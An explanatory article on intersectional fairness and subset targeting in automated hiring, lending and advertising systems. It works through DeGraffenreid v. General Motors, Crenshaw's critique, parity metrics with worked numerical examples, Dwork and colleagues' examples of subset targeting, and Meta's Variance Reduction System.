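# Intersectional fairness and subset targeting in automated decision systems

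## What do group fairness and intersectionality mean?

Group fairness is a family of statistical tests that compare how a decision procedure treats different groups of people, such as men and women, or Black and white applicants. Intersectional fairness extends the comparison to people who belong to several of those groups at once, such as Black women. This matters because an employer, a lender or a software vendor can pass the tests for sex and race separately while turning away most of the Black women who apply. Sometimes this happens by accident because of the data, but a vendor who knows the test can also do it deliberately, which computer scientists call subset targeting.

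American courts faced the problem long before it involved software. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women sued their former employer and the United Automobile Workers union over layoffs at GM's assembly plant in St. Louis. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit set out the largely undisputed facts in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Until May 1, 1970, GM kept women off the assembly line, except in areas where it could send them home after nine hours without disrupting production. The company cited state laws that barred women from working more than nine hours a day or around moving machinery, and conceded that its own height and weight limits may also have kept women out. Some women worked in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery, but none of them were Black, and before 1970 the plant employed only one Black woman, a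 janitor.

GM then hired 6 Black women for hourly production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973 the plant had 155 Black women among roughly 8,500 employees, or just under 2%, in a metropolitan area where they made up nearly 22% of the population. Emma DeGraffenreid, who had first applied in 1968, started work in June 1973 and lost her job seven months later, when GM cut the plant from 8,561 workers to 6,378 during a recession. The union contract required GM to lay off the newest workers first, and the January 1974 layoffs covered people hired after May 24, 1968. About a quarter of the plant's workers lost their jobs. Every Black woman except the janitor did, because GM had hired all the others in 1970 or later.

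The seniority rule took no account of race or sex, but the plaintiffs argued that it continued the effects of the old hiring policy, because a woman whom GM would not have hired in 1965 could not have nine years' seniority in 1974. They sued on behalf of Black women as a class under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), Judge Harris Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against the plaintiffs. He held that they could bring a case for "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". They had cited no decision that recognised Black women as a protected class, and he had found none. He thought that combining the remedies for race and sex would create a "super-remedy" that the drafters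 of the law never intended. He also worried that it would lead to new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

The judge considered the sex and race claims separately, and neither succeeded in his court. GM had employed women before Title VII took effect, so he saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate. Those women were white, or at least none of the women in the cushion room was Black. He considered the race claim viable but wanted to merge it with another suit already pending against GM. When the judge in that suit refused, the first judge dismissed the whole action. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit distanced itself from parts of his reasoning but upheld the dismissal of the Title VII claims, because the Supreme Court had just held that a genuine seniority system is lawful even if it perpetuates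 discrimination from before the Act. The race claim survived under a different statute. Other courts soon began to accept combined race and sex claims, though on inconsistent terms.

### Crenshaw's argument

The case is famous mostly because of the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who brought the word "intersectionality" into this debate. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argued that American law treats discrimination along a single axis, either race or sex. Courts decide whether a person would have fared better but for her race, or but for her sex, by looking at people who carry only one of those disadvantages. White women's experience becomes the standard for sex discrimination and Black men's the standard for race discrimination. A Black woman is then protected only where her experience matches one of theirs, and at GM it matched neither.

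In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, a Black woman who alleged discrimination in promotions had statistics showing a large gap between men and women. The courts would not let her represent all women at the company because she had complained as a Black woman, and they limited her to statistics about Black women, who held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts over the period. The judges observed that promoting just two Black women would have brought the group up to its expected share, and they declined to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall. In *Payne v. Travenol*, the court found extensive racial discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant but gave the remedy only to Black women, on the theory that their interests conflicted with Black men's.

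One court treated Black women as no different from white women, while others treated them as too different to represent anyone else. Crenshaw acknowledged that objecting to both could look contradictory, but replied that the contradiction arises only if discrimination has to come from one direction. She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a car from any side, or several cars together, can cause an accident. A Black woman may suffer the discrimination that white women face, the discrimination that Black men face, or both at once. She may also face discrimination directed at Black women in particular, which is not the sum of the other two.

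In a footnote about *DeGraffenreid*, Crenshaw points out that white men who sue for "reverse discrimination" are also making a combined claim, since white women do not suffer the alleged racial discrimination and Black men do not suffer the alleged sex discrimination. She had found no court that rejected such a claim from white men because it combined race and sex.

### From a score to a decision

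GM's layoff rule ranked people by one number, their date of hire, and cut the list at a certain point. Many automated decision systems work similarly. A statistical model takes in data about a person, such as a work history or a repayment record, and produces a score, often an estimate of the probability that the person will do well at the job or repay the loan. The operator separately chooses a threshold, and everyone at or above it gets the favourable decision. Where places are limited, the operator may instead work down from the highest score until the places are filled. Moving the threshold can change who is selected without changing the model or the scores.

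Software of this kind raises the same legal question for an employer as a written test or an interview. Title VII covers the procedures employers use to hire and promote. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2025), which enforces the law, issued guidance on how to check algorithmic tools for disproportionate effects.

In an invented example, an employer scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, which differ in a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the decision should not discriminate. Each score is either 0.8 or 0.3 and estimates the probability that the applicant would do the job well. The employer hires everyone who scores 0.8.

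| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Scored 0.8 and hired | 60 | 40 |
| Hired, and do the job well | 48 | 32 |
| Scored 0.3 and rejected | 40 | 60 |
| Rejected, but would have done it well | 12 | 18 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 48 of 60 = 80% | 32 of 50 = 64% |
| False positive rate | 12 of 40 = 30% | 8 of 50 = 16% |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here 60% and 40%. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so Group B's is 40/60, or about 0.67. *Statistical parity* means equal selection rates across the groups compared, which would make every impact ratio 1, well above this employer's 0.67 for Group B.

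American regulators have long used a looser standard, the *four-fifths rule*. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which five federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the 2024 version in the federal code (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". Group B, at 67%, falls below that threshold. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines gives an example with more groups. If an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants, the impact ratios for the last three groups are 85%, 80% and 75%, so only the American Indian figure triggers the rule.

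A ratio under 0.8 does not prove that the employer broke the law, but under the Guidelines the employer must then justify the procedure, usually with evidence that it predicts job performance. The agencies also called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb, and they allow exceptions in both directions. If an employer picks three of 20 men and one of 10 women, the ratio is 67%, but the agencies would not act on those numbers alone, because hiring one more woman would make the women's selection rate higher than the men's. Suppose instead that an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 94%, but Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. On a sample that large, the agencies would find adverse impact even though the ratio is above 80%.

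The rule's official standing is now in doubt, though this does not affect how the impact ratio is calculated. The Justice Department concluded on June 9, 2026 that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional, and OPM (2026), the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its regulations. National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the agency's interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines was already under White House review.

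Selection rates require only a list of applicants and decisions, but the remaining two criteria also require outcomes. *Equalised odds* means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across the groups compared. The true positive rate is the share of capable applicants (those who would do the job well) that the employer hires, and the false positive rate is the share of other applicants that it hires. In the table, a capable applicant has an 80% chance of a job in Group A and a 64% chance in Group B, so equalised odds fails. In practice, these rates are hard to measure because an employer seldom learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

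A score is *calibrated* if, among people with a predicted probability p, a share p turn out positive. Here the score is calibrated in both groups. Of the people who scored 0.8, 80% do the job well in both Group A (48 of 60) and Group B (32 of 40), and of those who scored 0.3, 30% do in each group. The same decisions are therefore fair by one standard definition and unfair by two others.

### Why the criteria conflict

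The trouble starts with the different shares of capable applicants, 60% in Group A and 50% in Group B. Call such a share the base rate, b, and write t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate. Then

selection rate = t × b + f × (1 − b).

Under equalised odds, an employer hires the same share of capable applicants (t) from both groups, and the same share of incapable applicants (f). The gap between the groups' selection rates is then (t − f) multiplied by the gap between their base rates, the proportions of applicants who are capable. If the base rates differ, the selection rates can match only when t equals f. In that case the employer is no more likely to hire a capable applicant than an incapable one, so its selection is no better than a lottery.

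Calibration and equalised odds also conflict. If the employer hired Group B at the same rates as Group A, 80% of capable applicants and 30% of the others, it would hire 40 of the 50 capable applicants and 15 of the 50 others. About 73% of those 55 hires would do the job well, compared with 80% in Group A, so being hired would no longer indicate the same chance of doing the job well in both groups. For a score with only two values, the conflict disappears when the base rates match or the predictions are perfect. A score with more values leaves more room to satisfy both, because calibration alone does not determine how many people above a threshold will succeed.

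Statistical parity is compatible with a calibrated score, but to hire 50 people from each group, the employer would have to pass over ten applicants from Group A who scored 0.8 and hire ten from Group B who scored 0.3. Sixty people in Group B have that score, and the parity requirement doesn't determine which ten of them are hired.

### Two uses of "intersectional"

If Group A is men and Group B is women, the table compares *marginal groups*, each made up of everyone who shares one value of one protected attribute. An analyst could split both columns by race and recalculate the figures for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. These are *intersectional subgroups*, whose members share values of two or more protected attributes. In work on automated systems, an "intersectional" analysis usually means a comparison of such subgroups.

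The federal agencies considered requiring employers to compare subgroups defined by both race and sex in hiring, but decided against it. Employers had to compare men with women, and racial and ethnic groups with one another, but the EEOC saw no obligation to compare Black women with white men. The stated reason was that neutral procedures with no adverse impact on any race or sex "are unlikely to have an impact against a subgroup". Employers still had to keep records, and the apparent exclusion of a subgroup could suggest discrimination.

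Crenshaw's concept of intersectionality is broader than the statistical practice. She studied how institutions produce disadvantage, including the courts that are supposed to remedy it. She thought that adding Black women to an existing framework would not be enough and that the framework itself had to change. Philosophers disagree about how far the statistical practice can be said to derive from her idea.

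The GM layoffs show how the two inquiries differ. A statistical comparison would find that about one in 155 Black women kept her job, compared with roughly three-quarters of everyone else, for an impact ratio below 0.01. Crenshaw's kind of inquiry would also examine the nine-hour laws, the near-total exclusion of Black women from hiring before 1970, the union contract that required the most recently hired workers to be laid off first, and the judge's refusal to consider race and sex discrimination together.

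## How can a system be fair to each group and unfair where groups overlap?

Suppose an employer uses software to screen 1,000 applicants. The software selects half of the men, half of the women, half of the white applicants and half of the Black applicants, so every impact ratio for race or sex alone is 1. But it selects only one in five Black women.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
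| White men | 400 | 185 | 46.25% |
| White women | 400 | 215 | 53.75% |
| Black men | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Black women | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All men | 550 | 275 | 50% |
| All women | 450 | 225 | 50% |
| All white applicants | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| All Black applicants | 200 | 100 | 50% |

Women reach 50% overall because white women do slightly better than average and outnumber Black women eight to one. Black applicants reach 50% because Black men do much better than average. Black women's impact ratio, measured against Black men, is 20/60, or 0.33. An employer that compares only men with women and Black applicants with white applicants does not calculate this ratio.

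To see how the numbers work, start with a system that selects half of every subgroup: 200 white men, 200 white women, 75 Black men and 25 Black women. Now take k places away from Black women. To keep the total for Black applicants at 100, the system has to select k more Black men, and to keep the total for women at 225, it has to select k more white women. That makes k too many men and k too many white applicants, and dropping k white men fixes both. The four counts are then

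200 − k, 200 + k, 75 + k, 25 − k.

The table uses k = 15. At k = 25, the system rejects every Black woman and still satisfies parity exactly. If k is negative, Black women and white men gain at the expense of the other two subgroups. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) gives an example with the same pattern as the table, in which lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women lose out while all four broad groups average 50%.

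Each subgroup gains or loses 15 selections, but this changes the selection rate by 3.75 percentage points for white men and white women, 10 points for Black men and 30 points for Black women. Losing a number of selections that barely changes a large subgroup's rate can exclude most members of a small subgroup.

### How much parity leaves open

With two attributes there are four selection rates. Setting the overall rate, equalising men with women and equalising Black with white applicants uses up three degrees of freedom, and k is the one left over. With d binary attributes there are 2^d subgroups but only d parity constraints, one for each attribute. The overall rate is not a disparity, so that leaves

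2^d − 1 − d

independent ways for subgroups to differ that no parity constraint touches. This comes to 1 for two attributes, 4 for three and 1,013 for ten. According to Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, real applications typically involve 10 to 20 attributes on which discrimination is prohibited. At 20, the count passes a million.

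In the best-known example, from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) imagine a population in which Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter. A classifier (a rule that sorts people into positive and negative cases) accepts all the Black men and white women and nobody else. It accepts 50% of men, of women, of Black people and of white people, but 100% of two subgroups and 0% of the other two. They call this *fairness gerrymandering*, whether or not it is intentional.

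In this example, neither race nor gender alone helps predict who is accepted, but the two together determine every decision. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) describes this distinction using a technique that divides the variation in a system's output among its inputs. Some of the variation may come from race alone, some from gender alone, and some only from their interaction. Testing parity for each attribute separately does not measure the interaction, which accounts for all of the variation in this example.

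Checking every pair of attributes is not necessarily enough either. Suppose an employer also records whether applicants are under 40, and all eight subgroups are the same size. The software counts how many of three descriptions fit an applicant (woman, Black, 40 or over) and selects the applicant if the count is odd. Logicians call this an exclusive-or rule. The selection rates are:

| | Under 40 | 40 or over |
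|---|---|---|
| White men | 0% | 100% |
| White women | 100% | 0% |
| Black men | 100% | 0% |
| Black women | 0% | 100% |

The software selects half of each of the twelve groups defined by two attributes, such as Black women, women under 40, and white applicants over 40, and half of each of the six groups defined by one. Only an auditor who combines all three attributes would find that the employer rejects every Black woman under 40. The classifier that accepts only Black men and white women follows the same rule with two attributes, and the rule extends to any number. For ten attributes, requiring parity for every pair adds 45 constraints and still leaves 968 possible disparities unconstrained.

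### Why ordinary training can produce the pattern

A vendor could choose k on purpose, but training can also produce such a pattern without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train a model to make as few errors as possible while keeping certain group rates equal. If the constraints cover only men, women, Black people and white people, training can satisfy them in whatever way loses the least accuracy.

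In *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020) derive the form of the correction, which changes the penalty for each kind of error for each person. The change is the sum of one term for each constrained group the person belongs to. If developers constrain race and sex separately, a Black woman gets the term for Black people plus the term for women, but no term specific to Black women.

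In a simplified case, suppose the uncorrected software selects just one of the 50 Black women and treats the other three subgroups almost alike. The selection rate is then 50% for men, 44% for women, about 50% for white applicants and 38% for Black applicants. Suppose also that each correction moves selection rates by a fixed number of percentage points. To reach parity at 50%, the procedure raises all women by 8 points and all Black applicants by 13.75 points, and lowers everyone by 3.75 points to keep the total at 500.

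| | Selected before | Combined correction | Selected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 of 400 | −3.75 points | 185 of 400 |
| White women | 198 of 400 | +4.25 points | 215 of 400 |
| Black men | 75 of 150 | +10 points | 90 of 150 |
| Black women | 1 of 50 | +18 points | 10 of 50 |

The table at the start of this section shows the result. Black women gain more than any other group, but most of the extra places go to white women and Black men together, who were not behind to begin with. Once these gains bring the averages for women and for Black applicants up to 50%, the constraints are satisfied and require no further correction.

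The accuracy target doesn't help much, because it counts every applicant equally and Black women are only 5% of the pool. A change that improves accuracy on white applicants by one percentage point raises overall accuracy by 0.8 points, enough to offset a 16-point drop in accuracy on Black women. The model also has few examples from which to learn what distinguishes the capable members of a small subgroup.

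Removing race and sex from the model's inputs does not rule this out. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* that other variables can stand in for them, as a home address can for ethnicity. They also show that broad categories can hide disparities within a single attribute. Using COMPAS, a dataset widely used to study predictions of reoffending, they trained a model to give similar average predictions for Caucasian and non-Caucasian people. That gap shrank, but differences among the non-Caucasian groups remained, as did the gap between men and women.

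Kearns and his co-authors later tested whether marginal constraints produce subgroup unfairness on real data, and in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) they report substantial cases.

### When separate tests are enough

The federal agencies assume that a procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to harm a subgroup. This is reasonable if the disadvantages add up without interacting.

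Suppose there are four subgroups of equal size. The software selects 60% of white men, and being a woman and being Black each lower an applicant's selection rate by 10 percentage points. It therefore selects 50% of white women, 50% of Black men and 40% of Black women. The average is 55% for men and 45% for women, so a comparison by sex shows the full 10-point penalty, as does a comparison by race. An employer can close both gaps only by removing both penalties, and then all four subgroups have equal rates.

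Unequal subgroup sizes complicate the comparison. In the pool of 1,000, Black applicants make up 27% of the men but only 11% of the women. A penalty for being Black would therefore lower the men's average more than the women's, which could offset a small penalty for being a woman. But if the penalties are purely additive and the comparisons by race and by gender both show exact parity, solving the two equations together gives zero for each penalty, whatever the subgroup sizes, as long as each subgroup has some members.

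An analyst can test whether the effects of race and gender simply add up. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) proposes fitting one statistical model that includes only race and gender, and another that also includes their combination. If the second fits significantly better, the harm to Black women is larger or smaller than the sum of a race effect and a gender effect. For the 1,000 applicants, the model without the combination would predict a 50% selection rate for everyone, so it would miss the disparity.

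Molina and Loiseau give a different set of conditions. They measure unfairness as the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest probability of an outcome across groups. They prove that intersectional unfairness cannot exceed the sum of the unfairness measured for each attribute separately if the protected attributes are independent of one another, both in the population and among the people who receive any given decision.

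Independence in the population is not enough by itself. With the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, race and gender are independent in the population but perfectly correlated among the people it accepts. A model can recreate such a link from other data even when an attribute is not an input. Molina and Loiseau consider their conditions too strong to expect in practice. For a yes-or-no decision, the conditions can hold for race and gender together only if at least one of the two has no effect on the decision.

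Small disparities can also compound. If race and sex are independent both among applicants and among those selected, the impact ratios for race and sex multiply. In that case, an employer that selects women at 85% of the men's rate and Black applicants at 85% of the white rate passes the four-fifths rule for both sex and race. But it selects Black women at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, of the rate for white men, below the 80% threshold.

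### Why subgroup parity protects the larger groups

Parity does carry over in the other direction. If all four subgroups have the same selection rate, then men, women, Black applicants and white applicants must have that rate too. The reason is that a marginal group's rate is a weighted average of the rates of its subgroups. For women in the pool of 1,000, it is

(400/450) × 53.75% + (50/450) × 20% = 50%.

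An average lies between the highest and lowest figures that go into it. If those figures are equal, the average equals them, but many different sets of figures can average 50%.

The same holds when parity is only approximate. Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama (2023) prove in *Intersectional Fairness* that merging subgroups into broader groups never widens the largest gap in selection rates or lowers the worst impact ratio. An employer that keeps every subgroup's selection rate within 5 points of every other's therefore also keeps the rates for men and women within 5 points of each other. In the pool of 1,000, merging reduces the largest gap from 40 points between subgroups to zero between marginal groups.

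This holds even when merging groups reverses the direction of a disparity. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) adapts figures from a kidney stone treatment study into a university admissions example with two genders, A and B, and two races, 1 and 2.

| | Gender A | Gender B |
|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 admitted (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
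| Both races | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Gender A has a higher admission rate within each race but a lower one overall, because most of its applicants belong to race 2, which has lower admission rates. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The widest disparity is in rejections, where one subgroup's rate is about 4.5 times another's. The ratio is 2.4 between the two races and less than 1.3 between the two genders. Foulds and colleagues prove that a limit on the ratio between any two intersectional subgroups also applies to each attribute alone and to every combination of fewer attributes, whether or not a reversal occurs.

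An exception arises when the fairness measure gives small groups a looser standard. Some methods multiply each subgroup's disparity by its share of the population, partly because rates for small groups are unreliable. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four subgroups of ten people each. A model makes a positive prediction for nine people in each of two subgroups and one person in each of the others. Every subgroup is 40 points away from the overall rate of 50%, but each is a quarter of the population, so its weighted disparity is 0.1. If the two favoured subgroups form one marginal group, that group has a positive rate of 90% and the opposite group has 10%. Each marginal group is half of the population, so its weighted disparity is 0.2. A tolerance of 0.1 would therefore pass all four subgroups and fail both marginal groups.

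Without such weighting, an employer need only equalise the most finely divided subgroups. Ten binary attributes define 1,024 of these, and parity among them guarantees parity for all 59,049 groups that can be formed by specifying any number of the attributes, including none. But a pool of 1,000 applicants would average fewer than one person per subgroup, which is too few to measure parity. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) concludes for this reason that developers cannot simply treat each intersection as a new protected group and apply the usual marginal methods.

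### Equalised odds and calibration

The same problem arises when fairness is measured by error rates instead of selection rates. If all 1,000 people in the opening table can do the job, the selection rates are true positive rates, and a capable Black woman has a 20% chance of being hired, compared with 50% for each marginal group. If none of them can do the job, the same numbers are false positive rates. Equalised odds requires both rates to be equal across the marginal groups, so it leaves two sets of disparities unconstrained, or 2 × (2^d − 1 − d) in total. Kearns and colleagues note that if half the people in every subgroup of their example are truly positive cases, the classifier has the same error rates for men and women and for Black and white people, but accepts either everyone or no one within each subgroup.

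If these rates are equal across subgroups, they are still equal across the marginal groups. The true positive rate for women is an average of the rates for white women and Black women, weighted by the number of capable applicants in each group. The false positive rate for women is a similar average, weighted by the number of applicants in each group who are not capable.

The same thing can happen with calibration. Suppose a lender gives each of 1,000 people a 50% chance of repaying a loan. Of these, 215 of 400 white men would repay, along with 185 of 400 white women, 60 of 150 Black men and 40 of 50 Black women. Half of each marginal group would repay, so the score is calibrated for men, women, Black people and white people. But Black women have an 80% chance of repaying, and a lender that requires a score of at least 60% would turn them all down. A score calibrated for each subgroup would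 also be calibrated for the marginal groups, because a marginal group's repayment rate at any given score is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates.

Calibration can also hide differences within a group that are unrelated to a second protected attribute. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender dealing with a community whose members are, on average, unlikely to repay. To maximise its returns, the lender might focus on predicting repayment in more profitable groups and give everyone in this community the same low score. If that score equals the community's average repayment rate, it is perfectly calibrated for the community, yet the lender refuses the members who would have repaid along with everyone else.

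## What is subset targeting?

A vendor that understands parity rules can give a protected group S exactly the selection rate that a rule requires and still deliberately choose which members of S to serve. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this *subset targeting* and points out that parity for S does not carry over to the subsets of S. Training sometimes produces the same pattern by accident.

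The chosen subset can be an intersectional subgroup, such as Black women, or any other part of S that the vendor can identify from its data, such as members who live in one district or who recently searched for a loan. If a rule requires the vendor to select 200 of the 1,000 people in S, the vendor can choose them in more than 10^200 ways, all of which satisfy parity.

Dwork and her co-authors had online advertising in mind. In 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* had described a tracking network that sorted a website's visitors into 66 market segments, which the bank Capital One used to choose which credit cards to show them. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups towards worse credit offers.

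In their example, a vendor shows an ad to members of S who are likely to want the product and to people outside S who are very unlikely to want it. With invented numbers, suppose S contains 1,000 of 10,000 people, and half of the viewers in S click on the ad, compared with 1% of the other viewers.

| | Members of S | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Saw the ad | 200 (20%) | 1,800 (20%) |
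| Clicked on it | 100 | 18 |

S makes up 10% of the people who saw the ad, the same as its share of the population, so exposure satisfies parity. But 100 of the 118 people who clicked, or about 85%, belong to S. The 20% exposure rate cancels out of the calculation:

share of clickers in S = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85.

The vendor now has a list of people who mostly belong to S, and a lender could send them to a page offering a more expensive loan. An auditor who counted clicks instead of views would find that 10% of S clicked, compared with 0.2% of everyone else. But a click is partly the viewer's own choice, so the vendor could attribute the gap to differences in taste.

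### Reaching or refusing part of a group

Under parity, an ad reaches S and everyone else at the same rate, so an advertiser who knows that someone saw it learns nothing about whether that person belongs to S. Dwork and colleagues use an example about HIV to show that this protection does not extend to subsets.

Suppose a parity rule protects people who are HIV-positive, and an advertiser especially wants to reach people with AIDS, the advanced stage of the infection. In a hypothetical population of 100,000, 1,000 people are HIV-positive, and 50 of those have AIDS. The advertiser shows its ad to 5% of the HIV-negative people (4,950) and 5% of the HIV-positive people (50), which satisfies parity exactly. But the 50 HIV-positive people it chooses are the 50 with AIDS, so no one else who is HIV-positive sees the ad.

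An advertiser can also use the same grouping to exclude people. An ad network could put the 50 people with AIDS into one category with 4,950 HIV-negative people, and the advertiser could then refuse to do business with everyone in it. The advertiser would turn away everyone with AIDS while rejecting HIV-positive and HIV-negative people at the same 5% rate.

Dwork and her co-authors describe the lost business as small, which is true as a share of all customers. It is larger relative to the number of people with AIDS excluded, because the advertiser gives up 99 HIV-negative customers for each of them. That ratio is the number of people outside the protected group divided by the number inside it. The advertiser can reduce the cost by giving up its 4,950 least profitable HIV-negative customers.

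A decision-maker loses less by excluding people when places are limited. With the swaps described in the previous section, an employer can turn away Black women, keep the hiring rates for women and for Black applicants unchanged, and still fill the same number of jobs. It loses only any difference in ability between the people it swapped.

### Choosing the wrong members of a group

A vendor can also satisfy parity by deliberately selecting unqualified members of S, so that their failures will justify turning S away in future. Dwork and colleagues call this the *self-fulfilling prophecy*.

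The employer in the first section had 100 applicants from Group B, of whom 40 had an estimated 80% chance of doing the job well and 60 had a 30% chance. Suppose it now has to hire 40 people from each group. It hires 40 people from Group A who each have an estimated 80% chance, and can expect 32 of them to do well. Group B's track record with the employer depends on which 40 of its applicants are hired.

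| How the employer picks 40 people from Group B | Expected to do the job well |
|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 32 (80%) |
| At random | 20 (50%) |
| Lowest scores first | 12 (30%) |

The selection rate is 40% in every row. An employer that chose the lowest scorers from Group B could later produce accurate figures showing that they did much worse than the people it chose from Group A. Choosing from Group B at random also makes the group look worse, and Dwork and her co-authors note that a vendor might do this without meaning to damage the group's record.

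They describe a version of this in job interviews, citing private correspondence with Tal Zarsky. Some firms apparently face audits of how many minority candidates they interview, but take less care to invite the strongest ones. The weaker candidates then compete with the best of the other applicants and lose. This is an anecdote, but it shows why it matters at which stage an auditor checks parity, since an audit of job offers would find a gap that an audit of interviews had missed.

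*Reverse tokenism* means deliberately rejecting a well-qualified person outside S to deflect complaints of discrimination against S. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a member of S, who complains of discrimination. The bank responds by pointing to an obviously better-qualified applicant from outside S whom it also refused. By turning away this one good customer, a "token rejectee", the bank can answer every similar complaint.

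This might defeat an individual's complaint, but it would do little to hide the gap in approval rates from a statistical audit. If the bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants outside S and 40% of those in S, one extra refusal outside S lowers that group's rate only from 60% to 59.9%. Subset targeting, by contrast, passes the statistical audit, but individuals can still ask why the vendor chose someone less suitable. To address these practices, Dwork and colleagues propose requiring similar treatment for similar people.

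### Intent, indifference and accident

The software in the previous section selected half of every marginal group but only 10 of 50 Black women. Its vendor might have compared several models that passed the parity tests and picked this one because it rejected Black women. Or the vendor might have noticed the 20% rate and released the software anyway, since the rule didn't cover it. Training might also have produced the 20% rate without anyone ever calculating it.

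A vendor has deliberately targeted Black women only if it chose the model because it disadvantages them. A vendor that noticed the disadvantage and did nothing is indifferent to them, and one that never checked for it has disadvantaged them by accident, perhaps negligently. The software and its decision on each applicant are the same in all three cases.

In an example from Dwork and her co-authors, the most talented students in S go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while outside S the pattern is reversed. A well-meaning organisation that doesn't know this might look for talent among people who studied economics. It would find the strongest candidates outside S but weaker ones within S, even if it selected from both groups at the same rate.

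An outsider who sees only the marginal rates cannot distinguish any of this from a system that selects half of every subgroup. Figures for race and sex together would show the 20% rate for Black women, but not the reason for it. Even those figures may look normal if the vendor has targeted a subset that no one has thought to measure, such as people at one stage of an illness.

More detailed data can rule out some explanations. In the hiring example, if all 40 people hired from Group B had the low score, an outsider with access to the scores could rule out random selection, which would produce that result with a probability below one in a trillion. But the outsider still could not tell a malicious employer from one that had sincerely looked for talent in the wrong subject.

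Dwork and Mulligan (2013), in *It's Not Privacy, and it's Not Fair*, argue that detecting a discriminatory effect often requires data about protected characteristics, which privacy rules can limit. They also doubt that publishing complex algorithms would be enough to root out bias. They suggest, among other things, running test files through a system and checking the results. An auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race and sex. A consistent difference in the results would show that the system responds to those characteristics, or to signals of them, but not whether anyone intended it to.

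Evidence of intent is more likely to come from inside the company: which models it compared, which subgroup figures it calculated, and why it chose the model it released. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) show how much such choices can matter. They trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software designed to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. They did this for ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. One type, logistic regression, had an average gap of about 20 percentage points, roughly twice that of the others. But on one of the ten divisions, its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four.

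A lender that reported only that division could present the least fair type of model as the fairest. The published figure would be the same whether the lender acted out of ignorance, to avoid paying for a proper search, or to deceive a regulator, so an outsider could not tell from it which was the reason. The experiment concerns the gap between men and women, not subsets of either, but subset targeting presents outsiders with the same difficulty. Black and colleagues recommend that developers document all their analyses and register their fairness tests in advance, which would let an investigator compare those records with the final choice.

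A vendor's later conduct can also be evidence. If the vendor leaves the software unchanged after a customer or regulator has shown it the figures for Black women, it can no longer call the result an accident.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta, the owner of Facebook, applies a form of parity to real advertisements. In June 2022 the U.S. Justice Department sued the company under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that its housing ad system discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the department alleged that the algorithms that determined who saw housing ads relied partly on protected characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled within days. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the legal maximum, stopped using one of its targeting tools for housing ads, and agreed to build the *Variance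 Reduction System* (VRS).

Meta launched the system for housing ads in early 2023, according to its *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), and later voluntarily extended it to employment and credit ads. In January 2025, a category for financial products and services replaced the credit category in the United States, according to Meta's *Ads and Commerce* page for developers.

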